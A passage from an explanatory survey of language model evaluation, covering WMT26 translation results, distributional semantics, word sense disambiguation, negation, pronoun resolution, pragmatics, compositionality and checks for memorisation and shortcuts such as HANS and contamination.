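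The task also became harder. The 23 language pairs included 11 new ones, and the texts came with instructions, for example to use a formal tone, follow a glossary or keep a file in valid JSON. Ignoring an instruction counted as a translation error. For spoken dialogue, the systems received an automatic transcript with mistakes, while the annotators judged the translation against the original video.

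The organisers presented the results in Budapest in November 2026, under the title *Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale*. LLM Reference's *Best LLM for translation* (2026), a page on a site that compares models, lists the average rank of some of the systems across language pairs:

| System | Average rank in the human evaluation |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.8 |
| Qwen-MT-Lumen | 6.8 |
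| GPT-5.5 | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.5 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | 22 |
| Command A+ | 26 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 29.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.1 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion weights | 41.5 |

Large general models and a specialised Qwen translation system lead the list, and the small open models are far behind. But an average rank doesn't show how large the differences in quality are, and the list leaves out most of the systems that research groups entered. One omitted system, Wayfinder, combines several language models and scored very well with an automatic judge. So Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best system on the list, may not be the best at WMT26.

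The same page's top recommendation for translation is Command A+, although four of the systems above it are much better. The site's rules exclude preview versions such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and leave several other models unranked. A reader who saw only the recommendation would badly misunderstand the results.

Automatic judges again disagreed with people. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) used a language model to rank the entries before the human results were known. The model gave GPT-5.5 an average rank of 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro an average rank of 10.5, the opposite of the order people gave them.

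Their judge also ranked machine translations that people had corrected well above translations that people wrote from scratch. The corrected translations came first or second in every language pair they were entered for, with an average rank of 1.3. Those written from scratch averaged 13.3, behind several machines. Kim and colleagues suggest that corrected translations may be more polished, or that the judge may prefer translations that stay close to the structure of the original and penalise the freer choices of a translator who starts from nothing. We can't tell from the judge's scores alone which explanation is right. If the second is, model judges will underrate good human translators.

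The deadline for WMT26 was 2 July 2026, and stronger models have come out since. Tencent tested several of them on 20 of the WMT26 language pairs, with model judges only:

| Model, with written reasoning | TransRubric | OpenAI model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92.57 | 83.46 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 91.34 | 83.51 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 89.49 | 81.73 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 89.46 | 83.04 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.19 | 81.27 |
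| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.10 | 79.19 |

Both model judges ranked the new Gemini last of these six, whereas people ranked an earlier Gemini above the other large models on LLM Reference's list. The models have changed since, so Gemini may really have declined relative to the others. But Kim and colleagues' judge also rated Gemini lower than people did, so model judges may undervalue how it translates. The order of the newer models is uncertain until people judge them too.

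Reasoning before answering helps a good deal. Without it, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 83.68 on the same texts instead of 92.57.

Models that score well on test sets can also make many errors in daily use. The Tencent team examined 5,000 of its previous model's translations of real material and found at least one inaccuracy in 56.0% of them and an omission or addition in 21.2%. The new model reduced omissions and additions by 74%, to about 5.5% of translations. Such errors are hard to notice because the surrounding text reads well, and a user who can't read the original can't check the translation against it.

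### Less common languages

On standard tests, the largest models score nearly as well on less common languages as on common ones, but smaller models do not. The table gives TransRubric scores from the Tencent team for three sets of languages. The last column covers translation between Mandarin and Tibetan, Uyghur, Mongolian, Kazakh and Cantonese.

| System | 31 languages, to and from English | 64 less common languages, to and from English | Mandarin and five other languages of China |
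|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, with reasoning | 95.17 | 93.84 | 92.12 |
| Hy-MT3, 30 billion weights | 94.82 | 92.74 | 83.85 |
| Hy-MT2, 30 billion weights | 92.06 | 67.75 | 79.51 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | 93.23 | 85.82 | 50.73 |
| Microsoft Translator | 89.12 | 79.38 | 55.82 |
| Gemma 4 E2B, a small model | 84.88 | 59.12 | 26.78 |

Size alone doesn't explain the differences in translation scores. Hy-MT3 is the same size as Hy-MT2, but Tencent increased the number of languages from 38 to 102, and the score on the less common ones rose by 25 points. Gemma 4 translates the common languages almost as well as GPT-6.1 Sol but scores more than 40 points lower on the languages of China. A good score in French or Japanese is therefore weak evidence that a model translates Tibetan well.

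The averages also hide differences between translation into English and translation from English, which is probably worse for many languages. Körner and colleagues' model was clearly better at translating into English than from it, and Brinton and colleagues found that the target language accounts for most of the variation in quality.

Judge models may be unreliable for rare languages, since a model that is weak in Uyghur may miss errors in it. On the five languages of China, GPT-6.1 Sol scores 92.12 and Hy-MT3 scores 83.85 with TransRubric, a gap of about 8 points. With the OpenAI judge they score 71.80 and 70.17, a gap of less than 2 points.

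When a language has almost no text online, developers can't simply train on more of it. Tanzer and colleagues (2024) found that models could translate such a language to some extent when given a grammar book for it in the prompt. Aycock and colleagues (2025), cited by Brinton and colleagues, later tested the parts of the book separately. They found that most of the improvement came from its example sentences with translations, and little from its explanations of the grammar. The models had therefore learned less from the explanations than the first result seemed to suggest.

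WMT26 included three languages of this kind: Ladin and Ligurian, from northern Italy, and Northern Sámi, from the far north of Europe. Tencent left all three out of its own comparison, so its WMT26 figures don't cover them.

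## How models learn and handle the meaning of words and sentences

To translate "bank" into German, a model has to choose between "Ufer" for the side of a river and "Bank" for the financial institution. Choosing well requires some information about meaning, most of which the model has to get from how people use words in text.

In the 1950s, the linguists Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth proposed that words used in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings, an idea known as the distributional hypothesis. For example, someone who has never heard of oolong but reads "a pot of oolong" and "she sipped her oolong" can work out that it is a drink, probably something like tea.

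### From counts to vectors

A program can apply the hypothesis by counting which words occur near each other. Raw counts are misleading, because "the" occurs near almost everything. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, therefore compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))]

Suppose a program collects a million pairs of neighbouring words. "Coffee" occurs in 1,000 of them, "cup" in 2,000, and both in 100. By chance, they would occur together in only 1,000 × 2,000 / 1,000,000 = 2 pairs. The real count is 50 times that, so the PMI is log₂ 50, or about 5.6. If "the" occurred in 50,000 pairs, including 50 with "coffee", the count would equal the number expected by chance, and the PMI would be zero.

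A word's PMI values with all other words can serve as its vector. "Coffee" and "tea" both have high values for "cup", "hot" and "drink", so their vectors are similar even if the two words never occur together. One weakness of this method is that a single co-occurrence can give two rare words a high PMI, about 10 if chance predicts 0.001 co-occurrences. Another is that opposites such as "hot" and "cold" occur in much the same contexts, so their vectors look almost like those of synonyms.

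The program word2vec, which Google researchers released in 2013, learns short vectors instead of storing a table of counts. In its best-known version, each word has one vector w for when it is the central word and another vector c for when it is a neighbour. For every real pair, the program also makes k false pairs by drawing random neighbours. It then adjusts the vectors so that the following formula gives the probability that a pair is real:

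P(real) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·c))

With k = 5, the training data would contain "coffee" with "cup" 100 times as a real pair and about 5 × 2 = 10 times as a false one. The best estimate is 100/110, or 0.91, which requires a dot product of ln(100/10), about 2.3. In general, the best dot product is ln(real count / expected count) − ln k, which is the PMI (with a natural logarithm) minus a constant, as Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2014. Vectors of a few hundred numbers can't reproduce the whole PMI table exactly, so word2vec in effect compresses it, and words with similar neighbours end up with similar vectors.

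Word2vec still gives "bank" only one vector, whereas the layers of a transformer adjust the vector to fit the context.

### When almost every context is new

Counting works for "coffee" because the word occurs often. But a language model predicts each token from all the text before it, and a passage of several hundred words hardly ever occurs twice. Nearly every long context in the training data therefore has only one recorded next word, so contexts can't be compared by the range of words that follow them.

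Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, point out that this conflicts with neural collapse, a theory from research on image classification. The theory covers networks trained to near-zero loss on equally common categories. Such a network should represent all examples with the same answer identically and place different answers equally far apart, so cars would be as far from trucks as from dogs. A language model in that state would have lost all information about what its contexts have in common. Yet real models evidently learn that "Mary broke the" calls for a rigid, inanimate object of moderate size.

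The three researchers trained small transformers on invented languages to see where the similarity comes from. In the simplest language, each input consisted of a unique number, a shade and a version of a shape, such as "768, dark red, small circle". The correct output for this example was a single token for "red circle". There were eight possible outputs, and under the training objective "red circle" was no more similar to "red square" than to "blue star".

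Early in training, the models nevertheless grouped the inputs by shared colour and shape. After 10,000 passes through the data, the grouping had weakened and the vectors were closer to the equal spacing the theory predicts. The largest models showed both stages most clearly, so a lack of capacity didn't cause the early grouping. Two more complicated languages, one of them with a tree-like grammar, gave similar results.

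This is probably because parts of a context recur even when the whole doesn't. "Dark red" and "light red" both come before the same four outputs, so the first updates push their vectors in the same direction. Zhao and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the first training step of a simplified model without attention already favours this kind of similarity. If the same happens in large models, the distributional hypothesis still explains how they learn meaning, but it applies to parts of contexts.

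It is unclear how far this result applies to large language models. The small models processed the same examples thousands of times, while a large language model processes most of its text about once and may never reach the later stage. Real text contains short contexts that recur, such as the first few words of a document, and these may also help.

### Choosing the sense of a word

Word sense disambiguation is the standard test of whether a system can tell which meaning a word has in a sentence. The system gets a sentence with one word marked, along with a list of that word's senses from WordNet, a large electronic dictionary, and picks the sense that fits. For "fields" in "An ancient stone church stands amid the fields", the list has 17 senses, including enclosed farmland, a battlefield and an open plain.

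*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the official answers were wrong. For years the best specialised systems had scored around 80%, and researchers had assumed that the systems were the problem. In the study, three lexicographers reviewed 363 suspicious items, which led to 211 corrected answers and 56 deleted items. The table shows how the same responses score against the original answers, a 2022 correction and the new one.

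| System | Original answers | 2022 correction | 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 92.1% | 94.9% |
| ConSeC, a specialised system from 2021 | 81.8% | 84.2% | 84.9% |
| Always choosing the most common sense | 58.9% | 61.3% | 61.6% |

About two thirds of GPT-5.5's apparent errors came from mistakes in the test. Versions of GPT-5.5 selected the items for review, which could have favoured that model, but the Claude and Gemini models also gained about 3 points from the last correction.

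Similar mistakes in their training corpus had also limited the older systems. When GPT-5.5 relabelled that corpus, 21% of its labels differed from the originals. ConSeC, retrained on the new labels with no other change, improved from 81.6% to 84.1% on the original test, whose answers came from people.

Many of the remaining errors may be on items with no single correct answer. All three lexicographers chose the same sense for only 35.5% of the 363 reviewed items. They differed, for example, on whether "evidence" in a sentence about a jury had its legal sense or its everyday one. After Philippov and colleagues merged senses that are practically the same, agreement rose to 63.1%. With the merged senses, a leading model agreed with the lexicographers about as well as they agreed with one another.

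A score of 95% shows that a model can match a word in context to the right definition when it is given all the definitions. Philippov and colleagues describe their figures as upper limits for this reason. The test doesn't measure whether a model could list the senses itself or recognise a use that isn't in the dictionary.

### Who did what to whom

Understanding a sentence takes more than knowing every word in it. "The lawyer saved the author" and "The author saved the lawyer" contain the same words, but the lawyer is the agent (the one who acts) in the first and the patient (the one acted upon) in the second. Linguists call agent and patient semantic roles.

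Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, tested how much a model learns about semantic roles from predicting text. They trained four small models on Wikipedia articles, then had them mark the answers to questions in a sentence, such as "Who took a walk?" in "The dog took a long walk in the park". In one condition they fine-tuned the whole model, and in another they froze the transformer layers and trained only the token embeddings and a small output layer. As a baseline, they trained the same parts of a model whose transformer layers had random weights.

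| F1 score | Smallest model (0.4 million weights) | Largest model (57 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Random layers | 24.2 | 26.1 |
| Pretrained layers, frozen | 36.4 | 44.7 |
| Everything fine-tuned | 44.6 | 65.8 |

In the largest model, pretraining accounts for 18.6 points, or 47%, of the 39.7-point gap between the random layers and full fine-tuning. In the smallest, it accounts for 60%. Pretraining adds more points in the largest model than in the smallest, but its share is lower because the gain from fine-tuning grows by more. A model learns part of what it needs to identify roles from next-word prediction, at least at this size and with only about 100 million tokens of text.

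A model may have this information even if it has little effect on how the model represents a whole sentence. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared the internal vectors of whole sentences in four models, the largest with 8 billion weights. They used events in which either person could have done the action, so that general knowledge would not reveal the roles. All four models represented "The lawyer saved the author" as more similar to "The author saved the lawyer" than to "The author was saved by the lawyer", which has the same meaning. People who rated such pairs judged the sentences with the same meaning to be more similar.

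The vectors mostly reflected sentence structure, but the models did contain some information about roles. A simple classifier using the attention weights of a single head in BERT could tell with 79% accuracy whether two sentences had the same agent and patient. Classifiers trained on the models' vectors mostly scored below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. People's similarity ratings indicated the right answer about 70% of the time.

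These experiments concern how small or older models store roles. They don't measure how often a current chatbot confuses the lawyer with the author, which would require asking it questions. Denning and colleagues deliberately avoided questions, because answering them also requires understanding the question.

### Entailment and negation

One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "She owns a poodle" entails "She owns a dog". Negation reverses the direction, so "She doesn't own a dog" entails "She doesn't own a poodle", but not vice versa, because she may own another kind of dog. A model that has learned only that poodles are dogs will get either the plain or the negated case wrong.

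A model also has to apply "not" to the right part of the sentence. "The man who isn't smiling owns a poodle" still entails that he owns a dog. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) describes ScoNe-NLI, a test with six sets of 200 items that differ in whether and where negation applies, including one set with no negation for comparison. A model that ignores "not", or that reverses its answer whenever "not" appears, should do well on some sets and badly on others, which an overall average would hide.

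Older models often ignored negation. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which larger models were even less sensitive to negation than smaller ones, unless they had received instruction training. In the paper's own tests, accuracy differed greatly between sentences with the same meaning, depending on whether the negation was a prefix such as "un-" or the separate word "not".

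Recent models still make surprising mistakes with negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models ordinary questions, such as "What is the capital of Spain?". When a model answered correctly, they asked it the negated version, "What is not the capital of Spain?". Any other city would have been correct, but the models often answered "Madrid" again. The eight models repeated their original answers in 37% to 71% of cases, with GPT-5.6 Luna at 52% and Claude Sonnet 5 at 40%.

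When the models did change their answer, they nearly always gave something of the right type, such as another city. They were more likely to repeat the original answer when they had been more confident in it. Yoon and colleagues traced the process in open models and found three changes after a negation:

- Some attention heads retrieve less information about the original answer, "Madrid".
- Other heads retrieve more information about the type of answer, a capital city.
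- Certain neurons in the feed-forward layers promote a favourite alternative, such as "Paris".

The model therefore weakens one answer and strengthens another, and it fails when the first answer is too strong. It also fails more often when the alternative it ranks highest is the original answer. According to the psychological research that Yoon and colleagues cite, people first think of the original meaning and use it to determine what to exclude.

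Some of the repeated answers could be reasonable guesses at what a user meant, because hardly anyone asks which city is not the capital of Spain. The high failure rates apply to questions that negate a familiar fact, so they don't measure how often models misunderstand "not" in ordinary sentences.

### Pronouns

The Winograd Schema Challenge, published in 2012, tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy didn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy. If the last word is "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. The two sentences have the same grammar, so the choice must depend on knowledge about objects and containers. The designers hoped this would make the challenge a test of common sense.

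By 2019 language models scored over 90% on the 273 items of the Winograd Schema Challenge, but few researchers took this as proof of common sense. Some items contained word associations that gave the answer away, and many were on the web. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) cites an estimate that up to 30% of the items may have been in the training data of Llama and other models. It also notes that replacing the pronoun with each candidate and comparing the probabilities is very close to what models do in pretraining, so the format is unusually easy for them.

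*WinoGrande* (2019) introduced a larger set of about 44,000 items and used a program to remove many of the associations that give away the answer. People scored 94.0% and the best model 79.1%. GPT-4 later reached 87.5%.

Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (*WinoWhat*, 2025) rewrote WinoGrande items so that the missing word came at the end. Every model they tested did worse on the rewritten items. The largest Llama 2 fell from 78% to 70%, and Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights fell from 74% to 68%. Gevers and colleagues conclude that WinoGrande overestimates the models' reasoning. They also found that memorised items had little effect.

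But they also had to change how they scored the answers. The original method compares the probability of the words after the gap, while the new one compares the probability of the two candidates. The new method gives an advantage to the more common word, as happens with unmatched pairs in grammar tests, so part of the drop may come from the scoring. The models are also several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

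Pronouns in real text are sometimes ambiguous. In "Anna told Maria that she had won", "she" could be either woman. Winograd items always have one correct answer, so they don't test whether a model can detect this ambiguity. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models could either resolve clear pronouns accurately or detect ambiguous ones, but could not do both at once. When asked what a pronoun referred to, the models gave an answer even when the pronoun was ambiguous.

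### Irony and other implied meaning

People often mean something other than what they literally say. For example, "The kitchen is a bit warm" may be a request to open a window. Linguists call the study of such meaning pragmatics. In *PILAPS*, Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026) tested eight models on pragmatics in English and Mandarin Chinese, using multiple-choice questions about irony, humour, metaphor, deceit, indirect requests and similar phenomena.

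Some items were short scenarios written for the purpose. Others came from dialogue in two television comedies, *The Big Bang Theory* and the Chinese series *My Own Swordsman*, with the characters' names changed. For irony, the model had to choose what the speaker meant, and for humour, it had to pick the line that completed the joke. These are the English results for four of the models, where guessing would give 20% to 25%:

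| Model | Irony, written scenarios | Irony, TV dialogue | Humour, written scenarios | Humour, TV dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 97.3% | 95.0% | 100% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.0% | 85.0% | 93.3% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion weights | 77.3% | 50.0% | 73.3% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion weights | 65.3% | 48.3% | 63.3% | 26.7% |

The best model recognises irony almost perfectly in both settings. Llama 3.3 does fairly well on the written scenarios but scores close to chance on jokes from television. A good score on sentences written for a test is therefore weak evidence of how well a model handles conversation. The dialogue set has only 60 items in each language for three phenomena, so small differences in scores mean little. For jokes, only the original punchline counts as correct, even if another ending might be just as funny.

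Scores also varied with language. Across all tasks, Llama 3.3 averaged 66.8% in English and 54.3% in Chinese, while the Chinese-made Qwen3 did slightly better in Chinese (75.3%) than in English (71.2%). Gemini did about equally well in both.

When the models misread dialogue, they chose the literal meaning more often than people did. *VakyArth* (2026) found the same tendency in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. Cao and colleagues reduced the proportion of literal errors by asking a model to consider what the speaker was thinking before it answered, but asking it to reason step by step slightly increased the proportion. They had switched off or minimised the models' built-in reasoning, so the scores may be lower than users would get.

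Multiple-choice questions also make implied meaning easier to find. An option such as "He means the opposite" hints that the remark might be ironic. A person reading an email or a chatbot in a normal conversation has no such list of options.

### New combinations of known parts

Anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" also understands "Paul loves Jerry". The usual explanation is compositionality, the principle that the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its words and how they are combined. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks would either fail to explain this ability or explain it only by imitating a conventional system of symbols and rules.

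It is hard to test the claim on a large language model, because its training text contains nearly every common construction. Researchers therefore train models from scratch on artificial data and leave out certain combinations. Millière and Buckner distinguish two results from this work:

| | In the training data | In the test | Result for standard transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New word in a known structure | A noun appears only as a subject | The noun appears as an object | Nearly perfect |
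| New structure | Phrases such as "on the table" describe only objects | Such a phrase describes a subject | Almost total failure in 2022 |

The models also failed when phrases were nested more deeply than in training, as in "the cup on the table in the room beside the kitchen". This seemed to show that transformers could put new words into familiar sentence patterns but couldn't extend the patterns.

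Later work found that the tests caused part of the failure. The models had to translate each sentence into a logical formula, and the format of these formulas contained accidental regularities. For instance, if phrases like "on the table" modify only grammatical objects in the training data, they never appear near the beginning of a sentence. A model can then learn a rule about position that fits all the training data but fails on every test sentence. According to Millière and Buckner, ordinary transformers improved considerably on new structures once researchers removed such regularities without changing the meanings. The near-zero scores of 2022 therefore aren't evidence of a basic limit, though better scores don't show that the models generalise as reliably as a system of explicit rules.

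Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni (2023) tried to teach the ability directly. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality, trains a transformer on a long series of small invented languages, each with its own random rules. In one language, "dax" might mean a red dot, "wif" a green dot and "dax fep" three red dots, and the model has to work out that "wif fep" means three green dots. Because the rules change every time, the model has to infer them from the examples instead of memorising what "fep" means. The trained model was as accurate as people on new instructions, and it made similar mistakes.

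Critics replied that the model had not learned real rules. Millière and Buckner report that it failed on trivial variations of structures it had learned, and that its answers depended on arbitrary details such as which invented word went with which meaning. It also could not handle more repetitions than appeared in its training data, whereas someone who understands "three times" and can count can also follow "seven times".

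Whether Lake and Baroni's model succeeds depends partly on what it is compared with. It fails when compared with a computer program that applies a rule, because the program gets every case right. People are less consistent, and the model was built to match them, including their errors. But if people can easily handle the variations that the model gets wrong, it fails by the human standard too.

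## Telling a skill from memorised answers and shortcuts

A model may score well on a test because it has the skill the test is meant to measure, because it has memorised the answers, or because it relies on a shortcut, a surface pattern that gives right answers on the test without the skill. Testers can tell these explanations apart by changing the test so that each one predicts a different score.

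### How to check a high score

1. Look for contamination, meaning test items or close copies of them in the training data. If the developer publishes the data, search it for long strings of words from the items. If not, compare the model's scores on items published before and after its training data ends.
2. Write new items that need the same skill.
3. Change the wording, the names and the irrelevant details without changing the right answer. Then make a small change that does alter the right answer. A model with the skill should keep its answer in the first case and change it in the second.
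4. Run a baseline that can use only surface cues, such as a program that counts word sequences, or the same model on items with the key words deleted.
5. Run every item several times, and count how often the model gets all the attempts right.
6. Give people the same items, instructions and practice as the model.

Each check can miss something. A search for exact strings won't find a translated copy of a test item, and new items written from the old templates may contain the same shortcut.

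Models are best compared with people item by item. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compares people with 42 open models on everyday reasoning questions. People's accuracy was about 5 percentage points higher on items where a model's preference for the right answer was one standard deviation stronger than usual. Adjusting for how common the wording was barely changed this result. Some of the items that models get wrong are therefore hard for people too.

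Reading a model's written reasoning cannot reliably replace these checks. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes an experiment from Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University in which replacing correct reasoning steps with incorrect or irrelevant ones did not lower a model's results on a formal reasoning task.

### Word overlap and HANS

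The best-known shortcut in language testing concerns judging whether one sentence entails another. Researchers used to train classifiers for this task on MNLI, a large set of sentence pairs from crowd workers. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that the classifiers had learned a crude rule that the first sentence entails the second if it contains all the second's words. This rule gives the right answer for "The judge was paid by the actor" and "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong answer if the first sentence is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge".

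In MNLI's training examples, 2,158 pairs fit the rule and 261 contradict it, so the rule is right 89% of the time. About half of the exceptions have a negation in the first sentence only, and a classifier could get those right by learning a second shortcut that checks for words like "not".

McCoy and colleagues then built HANS, a set of 30,000 pairs for which the rule gives the right answer only half the time. The four classifiers they tested, including BERT, all did well on MNLI's own test, but scored below 10% on most types of pair that break the rule, where guessing would give 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". A score that far below chance suggests that the model was using this particular rule. Adding examples like those in HANS to the training data reduced the problem, so the problem came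 at least partly from the training data.

BERT still fails in this way if developers train it as they did in 2019. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT with ordinary fine-tuning got 1% to 10% right on the three groups of pairs that break the rule. The best correction that didn't harm its other answers raised this to between 19% and 55%. BERT's overall HANS score of 52% is the average of nearly perfect results on one half of the test and nearly complete failure on the other, so it doesn't mean that BERT was guessing.

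A chatbot that classifies from a prompt doesn't have to learn entailment from MNLI, so it is less likely to pick up this rule. It can also make the opposite mistake and reject inferences that are valid. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), adding a formal diagram of each sentence's meaning to the prompt made GPT-4o do this too often.

Surface cues still contribute to the scores of large models, however. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) measures what remains of a score when the testers delete every noun:

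share kept = (score without nouns − chance) / (normal score − chance)

DeepSeek-V4-Pro normally scores 74.2% on MNLI, where chance is 33.3%. With the nouns removed, it scores about 53.3%, so it keeps 20.0 of its 40.9 points above chance, or 49%. RTE in the table is an older entailment test. ANLI's annotators deliberately wrote items that fooled the models of the time (*Lost in Inference*, 2024).

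| System | MNLI | Share kept | RTE | Share kept | ANLI | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, a fine-tuned relative of BERT | 87.8% | 72% | 70.8% | 19% | 56.1% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56% | 80.1% | 48% | 71.4% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49% | 88.5% | 37% | 57.7% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36% | 85.6% | 17% | 63.6% | 23% |

Some of the 49% may come from sources other than shortcuts, since the remaining words sometimes justify an answer and a model that has memorised an item may recognise it without its nouns. But a model can get much of its MNLI score without information about who or what the sentences describe. The figures also depend on the scoring. Without nouns, DeepSeek gave its most common answer to 65% of the items, up from 38%, and without a correction for this bias, the share it kept would have been only 22%.

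### Block's machine

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by finding the user's words in a table of all possible exchanges and giving the stored reply. Such a machine could pass any test of conversation, and Block used it to argue that passing isn't enough for intelligence. People who say that language models only repeat their training data are comparing them to something like this machine.

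No language model could store such a table. Even with only ten sensible choices for each token, there would be 10²⁰ different texts of 20 tokens, or more than 60 million for every weight in DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Millière and Buckner cite research showing that models memorise some training passages word for word, but have a limited capacity to do so and also write text that is not in their training data.

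New text alone is weak evidence of skill, since a program that strings random words together also produces it. The answers must also be right, as when an induction head continues a random sequence.

### Interpolation and extrapolation

The stronger objection is that models only work out answers from similar cases in their training data, which doesn't require a complete table of answers. Statisticians call this interpolation, and they call making predictions where there are few or no similar examples extrapolation. A curve fitted to measurements between 0 and 30 degrees may be accurate at 15 and useless at 80. These sceptics accept that models can answer new questions, but expect them to fail on unfamiliar kinds of question.

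The objection that a model succeeds only because it has seen similar examples in training is testable only if someone decides in advance what counts as similar. "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge" use the same words but differ in meaning. If a critic identifies a resemblance to the training data only after seeing each success, no result could count against the objection.

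A drop in accuracy when a task becomes less familiar but no harder would suggest that a model relies on memorised answers or shortcuts. Equal accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar versions would count against this, and that evidence is stronger if the researchers controlled the model's training data. Ahuja and colleagues did so in their agreement experiment, and their models still handled a sentence structure that was missing from the training text.

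### Common and rare versions of a task

Researchers have less control over the training data of large models, but they can compare how these models do on common and rare versions of a task. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that models trained to predict the next word would do better when the task is common or the answer is probable, even where probability should make no difference.

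One of their tasks was to decode a message in which every letter was shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Shifting by 13 places is a popular way to hide spoilers online, and it is over 100 times as common in internet text as shifting by 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded a 13-place message as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning," but wrongly decoded the 12-place version of the same message as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

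Arithmetic gave similar results. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply the same number by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

| Task for GPT-4 | What varied | Accuracy, common or probable | Accuracy, rare or improbable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate into Pig Latin, a children's word game | Version of the game | 42% | 23% |
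| Reverse a list of words | Correct answer | 97% | 53% |
| Decode a shifted message | Correct answer | 51% | 13% |
| Encode a message by shifting 13 places | Input | 21% | 11% |

A program that followed the decoding rule exactly would score the same on probable and improbable messages, while one that could only recall stored sentences would almost never decode an improbable message. GPT-4's results lie in between, as if it partly applied the rule and partly guessed a likely sentence. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) extended the tests to five models in the journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, and found the same effects. They claim only that improbable cases are harder for models, and that a better prompt can raise accuracy considerably.

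Training a model to reason reduces the effect. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests with OpenAI's o1. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%. Differences can be hard to detect when scores are near 100%, so the researchers made some tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting them alphabetically than in reverse. Its accuracy at decoding messages still ranged from 47% for the least probable to 92% for the most probable, and it generally used more reasoning tokens on improbable ones.

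Some of the remaining difficulty comes from the prompt. In *Strategy-Induct* (2026), automatically written instructions improved decoding most for the less common shifts, possibly because they explained what to do at the end of the alphabet. All the models in these studies are older than today's leading ones, so the size of the effect in current models is uncertain. Testers can easily check for the effect by adding a rare version of the task.

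### Defining a concept and using it

Definitions are common in training text, so a model may be better at giving one than at applying it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that this undermines the use of human exams to test models. An exam can cover only a small part of a subject, but it works for people because they misunderstand things in a few predictable ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define it wrongly and write faulty haikus. If a model can define a haiku correctly and still misuse the idea in ways that no person would, the exam is not a valid test of the model. The researchers call such apparent understanding "potemkin understanding", after the legendary villages that were only façades.

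"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the tasks that required writing an example, 40% of those that required editing one, and about 27% of those that required deciding whether something was an example. The paper reports the last figure as 55% because it uses a scale on which random guessing counts as 100%.

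In one case, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme and then recognised that they didn't. To measure how often models contradict themselves, Mancoridis and colleagues had each model write examples and later judge them. On the same scale, GPT-4o scored 0.64, meaning it disagreed with itself about 32% of the time. Two models that reason before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, scored only 0.03 and 0.04. Despite its consistency, DeepSeek-R1 was worse than DeepSeek-V3 at using the concepts in editing tasks, failing 52% of them compared with 36%.

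One objection is that a single definition wouldn't prove that a person understands a concept either. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore also required several correct classifications before crediting a model with the concept, but this improved its later answers only modestly. A second objection is that people might fail the same tasks. The researchers respond with examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make, rather than with an error rate for people. The missing error rate matters because their argument depends on people not failing in this way, and many students can recite a definition that they can't apply.

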